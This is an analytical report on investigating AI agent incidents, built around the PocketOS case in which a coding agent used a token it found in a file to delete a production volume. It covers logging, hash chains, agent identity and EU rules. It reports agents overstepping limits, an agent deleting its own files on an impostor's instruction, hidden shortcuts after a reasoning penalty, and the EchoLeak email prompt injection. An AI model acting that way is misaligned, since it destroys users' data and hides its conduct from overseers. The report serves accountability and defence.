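Only the claim about guessing would explain the choice, and it is the hardest to confirm. Crane's post does not include any reasoning that the model wrote before sending the request. Such reasoning would be better evidence than the confession, because it would have been in the context when the model produced the command and could have influenced it.

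Judges also depend heavily on such reasoning, which is a problem if it leaves out what mattered. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the text-game runs, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, from nearly 60% to 15% or less.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

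The result concerns one training run with an unusual mistake, so it does not show how often other models leave shortcuts unmentioned. It does show that when an agent's reasoning omits something, the omission is only weak evidence that the model did not process it. An investigator who finds a plan to delete a volume in the reasoning before the deletion has good reason to think the plan played a part. But if the reasoning never mentions live data, the investigator cannot conclude that nothing in the model's processing reflected the risk.

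The confession may still help investigators work out whether the rule was in the agent's context at the time of the deletion. If the quoted rule matches the agent's actual instructions, and the trace shows that the agent did not look it up afterwards, the rule was in the context when the agent replied. It was then probably there during the deletion too, since a harness normally sends standing instructions with every call. A lost instruction, the apparent cause in Yue's case, would therefore be an unlikely explanation for PocketOS. Investigators could then concentrate on why the model requested the deletion with the rule in its context, and why nothing in the harness stopped the request.

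## What records an investigation needs

Anyone with the right records could check most of the PocketOS agent's claims about itself, but no single company is likely to hold all of those records. PocketOS and Cursor are the most likely to have the trace. Railway's servers received the delete request, and only Anthropic knows how it trained the model. Some useful evidence predates the run, such as the wording of the screen on which Crane created the token.

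Public accounts of incidents tend to leave out the records an investigation needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the model's inputs and its written reasoning to tell these two faults apart, and they might need different repairs.

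### What each question requires

**Cause.** To work out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator has to reconstruct the situation just before the harmful step. This requires the model's complete input, the versions and settings of the model and harness, every tool call with its result, and the state of the service the agent acted on. Ezell and colleagues want logs from each component, because a filter or another part of the harness may have altered the model's input or output. They also want developers to log changes between versions so that investigators can tell whether an update introduced a fault. The state of the outside service is easy to overlook. A trace might contain a volume's identifier without showing that the live product depended on that volume.

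**Authority.** The investigator needs to know who delegated what to whom, within what limits and until when. The record of each approval should include what the person saw, since someone who clicked "allow" under a one-line summary may not have seen the command. Ezell and colleagues would also record how the agent gained access to each tool, such as through credentials from the user or developer, or through an account it created for itself. In the PocketOS case, the agent gained access through a credential it found in a file.

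**Responsibility.** Judging responsibility requires records of what each person or company knew, which warnings they gave, and when. Hu and colleagues chose an objective test of foresight partly so that nobody could escape responsibility by keeping incomplete documents. Earlier bug reports, safety tests and customer complaints therefore matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds records of the safeguards a company had documented, the risks it had accepted, and who could approve an action or escalate a problem. In the Cline case, Khan's private report of 1 January is the most important record for judging responsibility, because it shows that someone had warned the company.

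**Spread between agents.** The investigator needs each instruction's source, its exact text, and a record of every agent and file it passed through. Ash saved the address of a "constitution" that Negev could edit at any time, so a log containing only the address would not show which rules Ash received on a particular day. The harness would have to save a copy of the page each time Ash opened it. Even a full copy may be hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents could drift into forms that people cannot read.

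### A sample record of a deletion

The table shows what a record might contain for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. All the details are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Token T-17, created by the owner on 3 February to manage web addresses; allows every operation in the account; never expires | Cloud host |
| Warning at creation | Copy of the screen the owner saw; it did not list what the token could do | Cloud host |
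| Task and authority | Owner asks agent A-9 to repair a login in staging; it may edit staging but not delete storage; authority ends at 18:00 | Deployer |
| Versions and settings | Model and harness versions; full standing instructions; approval prompts off since March | Agent maker and model developer |
| Step 41 | Login fails because of a credential mismatch | Agent maker |
| Step 42 | Agent searches the files and opens one containing T-17 | Agent maker |
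| Step 43, input | All the text the model received | Agent maker |
| Step 43, output | The model's written reasoning, then a command to delete volume V-3 | Agent maker |
| Approval | None requested; the setting "run all commands" applied | Agent maker |
| Request received | 15:02:07, token T-17, delete V-3; no agent identifier supplied | Cloud host |
| State before | Staging and production both use V-3; latest backup 02:00 that day, with a second copy off-site | Cloud host |
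| Result | V-3 erased at 15:02:09; backups no longer visible to the customer; off-site copy intact | Cloud host |
| Notice and recovery | Owner reports the loss at 15:11; host's staff open a case at 15:40; data restored at 16:20 | Both |
| Links | Trace identifier 7f3a, and a fingerprint of the previous entry | Everyone |

The log identifies the token by a label and leaves out the secret. Otherwise, the log would be another file where an agent could find a working credential.

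### Which PocketOS disputes it would settle

Records like these would settle several disagreements between Crane and Railway. The host's list of token types would show what Crane's token allowed and whether he could have chosen a narrower one. The storage entries would show whether the deletion had erased the backups or only hidden them, and which copy Railway used for the recovery. Dated messages would show when Railway's staff learned that a customer's data was missing, and so how the two days before the recovery were spent.

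Cursor has given no public account of the incident. The harness's log could show whether the guardrail checked the command and allowed it, or never received it.

A copy of the screen would show what Crane could have read, but the record would not settle whether Railway had made the token's scope clear enough, because people could still disagree about how much a cloud host should explain to a busy customer. Other customers' understanding is also relevant. When a user called sungkhum asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply was "Scoped API keys would be nice though". Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens already existed. If regular customers did not know about them, that supports Crane, but a few comments from people who had probably just read his post are weak evidence. Showing the screen to a sample of customers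 and asking them what the token could do would be more informative.

Evidence of what Railway knew is similarly limited. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab described the software that delays volume deletions by default. The post shows that the company had built the protection, but not why the API lacked it. Only internal messages could show whether someone had considered a delay for the API and rejected it.

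### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent with command-line access may be able to change or delete a log on the same computer. Ash deleted its own memory and settings files when someone posing as its owner told it to. Logs can also be lost by accident, as would have happened if PocketOS had kept its only log on the volume that was deleted. A separate program should therefore capture the log and send it to storage that none of the agent's credentials can alter.

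Chen and colleagues collected their traces with a program of this kind. It sits between the agents and the language model and copies each request, each response and the tool interactions that follow. The agents need no changes. But the program records only what passes through it. If an agent writes a script that goes on deleting files after the session ends, the evidence will be in the logs of the computer or the cloud service.

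A company that controls its own log could edit it after a loss. A hash chain makes these edits detectable. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and in a hash chain each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. The table uses a toy rule: multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add a number that stands for the entry's text, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

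| Entry | Number for its text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens a file containing a token | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2. Agent sends a delete request | 61, altered to 40 | 36 | 15 |
| 3. Service reports the volume deleted | 14 | 22 | 59 |

For the original second entry, 3 × 25 + 61 = 136, which leaves 36. If someone rewrites that entry as a harmless check, its number becomes 40 and its fingerprint 15. The third fingerprint then changes from 22 to 59, even though nobody changed the third entry. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

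Someone who controls the whole chain could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or drop the last entry, and still present a consistent log. Someone else therefore has to hold a recent fingerprint, so they can see that a log ending in 59 doesn't match the 22 they received earlier. In Du and Chen's Audita system, the vendors, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same fingerprint for each sealed batch of messages.

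Audita also checks for gaps in the log. If a message cites another that isn't there, Audita marks the cited message as missing and works out what each possible version of events would imply. Suppose that, in the earlier vote by three reviewers, the log contains two approvals and a receipt for the third vote, but not the vote itself. Each approver's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the third agent approved and 1 if it refused, so the result should be given as a range from 1/2 to 1. Deleting a record can therefore create doubt, but it cannot raise the minimum responsibility of an agent whose own messages are all intact.

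An intact log can still be wrong. If a harness records the wrong model version, the chain preserves the mistake. Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals the keys agents use to sign messages and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. Neither assumption is safe with agents like the one at PocketOS, which searched files for credentials. A signing key in a file the agent could read would be as exposed as Crane's token was.

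### Showing which agent acted, and for whom

In the sample record, the cloud host knows that somebody used token T-17 but not that an agent did. This is a common problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warns that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, audit logs don't show whether the agent or the person took an action. Members of the foundation report that private equity firms have set up AI assistants this way for email and shared documents. Railway's software may have the same weakness. The simplified code in Abdelwahab's earlier post passes along the identity of the user who started a deletion. For a request like the PocketOS agent's, that user would presumably be the account holder.

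In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, wrote that each agent needs unique identifiers and credentials tied to the user or system operating it. Chan and colleagues had proposed something similar in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). Their identifier tells other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and it can link to further information, such as the underlying system and the companies behind it. With such an identifier, the rental company in the earlier example could at least find out whose agent had corrupted its bookings.

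An identifier shows which agent acted but not whether anyone authorised the action. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in guidance that a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments or change contracts while its actions look legitimate in the logs.

South and colleagues (2025) address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a paper that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes in its work on agents and consumers. They extend existing login standards with three linked credentials:

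1. One identifies the user.
2. One identifies the agent.
3. A delegation credential, which the user signs, states what that agent may do for that user and when the permission expires.

The service checks all three before it acts and can keep them as evidence. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. In the invoice example, the mailing agent would present a credential allowing it to send one reminder to each of 12 addresses within the hour. If it tried to send a thirteenth message, the mismatch would appear in the record, and a service that enforced the limit would refuse to send it.

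Such credentials would have protected PocketOS only if Railway had stopped accepting old tokens for deletions. A signature also doesn't show that the user understood what they signed, just as creating a token didn't show that Crane knew what the token could do.

### Linking records across companies

Suppose the office manager's invoice agents again belong to three companies, and one customer's private notes reach another customer. Each company may have a good log of its own agent, but the investigator still has to match entries across the three logs. A trace identifier makes this possible. It is a random number, such as 7f3a in the sample record, that the first company generates and attaches to its request. Every later company records the number and passes it on.

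Srinivasan wants the law to require handover records that show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Several standards already cover parts of this.

**OpenTelemetry** is an open project that programmers use to follow requests through complicated software. Its conventions for agents give standard names to events such as calling a model, starting an agent or running a tool. Srinivasan describes them as essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would need. The project still marked the 2025 versions as under development. By default, they left the full text of inputs and outputs out of the log, because that text can be long and sensitive. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still lack the model's inputs, which investigators need to find the faulty step.

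In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for delegated access called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. Under this standard, a credential can name both the person who delegated a task and the party now acting for them, and it can list earlier parties in the chain. Services do not use the earlier parties to decide whether to allow a request, but an investigator could use the list to reconstruct who passed the task to whom. In 2025, engineers submitted drafts to adapt OAuth to AI agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing until the IETF adopts it.

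In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems. It covers AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked basic questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and what information the identity should include. The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In their responses, two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In September, NIST (2026) finished guidelines on protecting access tokens,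 and in October, Booth (2026) followed with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Work on identity and authorization controls for AI agents is mostly preparatory. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a demonstration project as a future step. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US official Doug Cossa said in August that government agencies themselves had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity.

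Trace identifiers also fail to link sessions that share text through a file. If one agent saves a planted instruction to a file and another opens it three days later, the second agent's session begins with a new identifier. To connect the two sessions, the harness would have to record who wrote each file and which version the second agent read.

### What the European Union's AI Act requires

The AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties to keep logs, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure.

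| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months; monitor the system; report serious incidents to the provider |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to national authorities |

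Under Article 73, a provider normally has up to 15 days to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the limit falls to 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The rule is useful because a quick repair like Railway's can make the original failure harder to reproduce.

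For most systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of the log but does not list the fields it must contain, so a provider could perhaps comply by recording an agent's actions without the model's full inputs. The deployer and the agent maker must keep only logs "under their control", so neither has to obtain logs that another company holds.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The logging obligation was therefore not yet in force in August 2026, when Du and Chen wrote that it was. Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

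Even once these articles apply, they probably would not cover a case like PocketOS, because a general coding agent is not high-risk just because it can delete a company's database. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the postponement does not affect that duty. But a serious incident must involve harm such as death, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. It is unclear whether a temporary loss of business data would count as damage to property.

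American reporting laws are narrower still. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would require anyone to report a deleted booking database. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, and the incidents it lists include loss of control that causes death or injury and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act defines incidents the same way.

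### How much to keep, and who may see it

Storing the full input to every model call takes little space for one run, even though the harness sends most of the earlier text again at each step. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words, saving the whole input every time would take 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 words, or about 30 megabytes of plain text. Saving only the new words would take 100,000 words, about a fiftieth as much, and an investigator could rebuild each input from them. The log must also include any summary the harness wrote to replace older messages, because the summary would show whether an instruction like Yue's had been lost. Storage needs grow for a company with millions of runs or agents that work from screenshots.

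Finding the important entries is harder. Companies use automated monitors to search their logs, but these miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company may therefore learn about a failure only when a customer complains, and by then it may have deleted the log.

In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. American courts generally expect companies to preserve relevant records once they can see that a lawsuit is likely, but that doesn't help if the records are deleted before anyone notices the harm. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it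 when someone reports an incident, and keep records longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

Records about credentials need a different rule because a credential may be older than the run that uses it, as Crane's token was. A token that never expires may cause harm years after someone creates it, so the record of its purpose and the warnings shown with it should be kept for at least as long as the token works.

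**Privacy.** A complete trace may include customers' names, private emails and medical details that the agent read. Companies can replace names with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that undo this kind of protection. Hash chains partly solve this problem. The company puts a message's fingerprint in the chain and stores the message itself under tighter access. An investigator can later use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered the message. If privacy law requires the company to erase the message, the rest of the chain remains valid. The company should add random text to the message before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as a name, and test whether the fingerprints match.

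Agent makers may want to keep their standing instructions or code secret from competitors, and model developers will protect the model itself. Ezell and colleagues propose including basic details, such as the exact model version, in every incident report and letting approved investigators examine sensitive material in a secure setting. For severe incidents, this could include using the same model version to rerun the failure. But outsiders would then have to trust investigators without seeing their evidence, and regulators may lack the expertise to examine it well. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries of trends.

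### Records that incriminate the people who keep them

Detailed records can be the best evidence against the company that kept them. If an engineer writes that the API should delay deletions and a manager refuses, a claimant will want that message. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. Europe's new product liability rules penalise a company that refuses to hand over relevant evidence, but they may have little effect on a company that never recorded any. A law requiring companies to keep specified records would stop them from gaining an advantage by keeping none.

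Aviation deals with a similar problem by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators look for causes beyond the last person to touch the controls. Ezell and colleagues describe a common scheme that covers unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. In the United States, claimants cannot use the accident board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they can often avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional.

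Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no dedicated, secure system existed for sharing detailed data on AI incidents. A confidential scheme would be especially useful for near misses, such as an agent's delete request that a customer cancels within 48 hours. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them, and companies have little reason to publicise them.

Aviation's model would have to be applied to AI agents with care, because air accident investigators have legal powers to secure the wreckage and flight recorders, but most evidence about an agent is on the servers of the companies involved. A scheme for AI agents could protect investigators' conclusions and what employees tell them in confidence, but it should leave the logs available as evidence, because without them the rental companies that lost bookings could not prove their claims.
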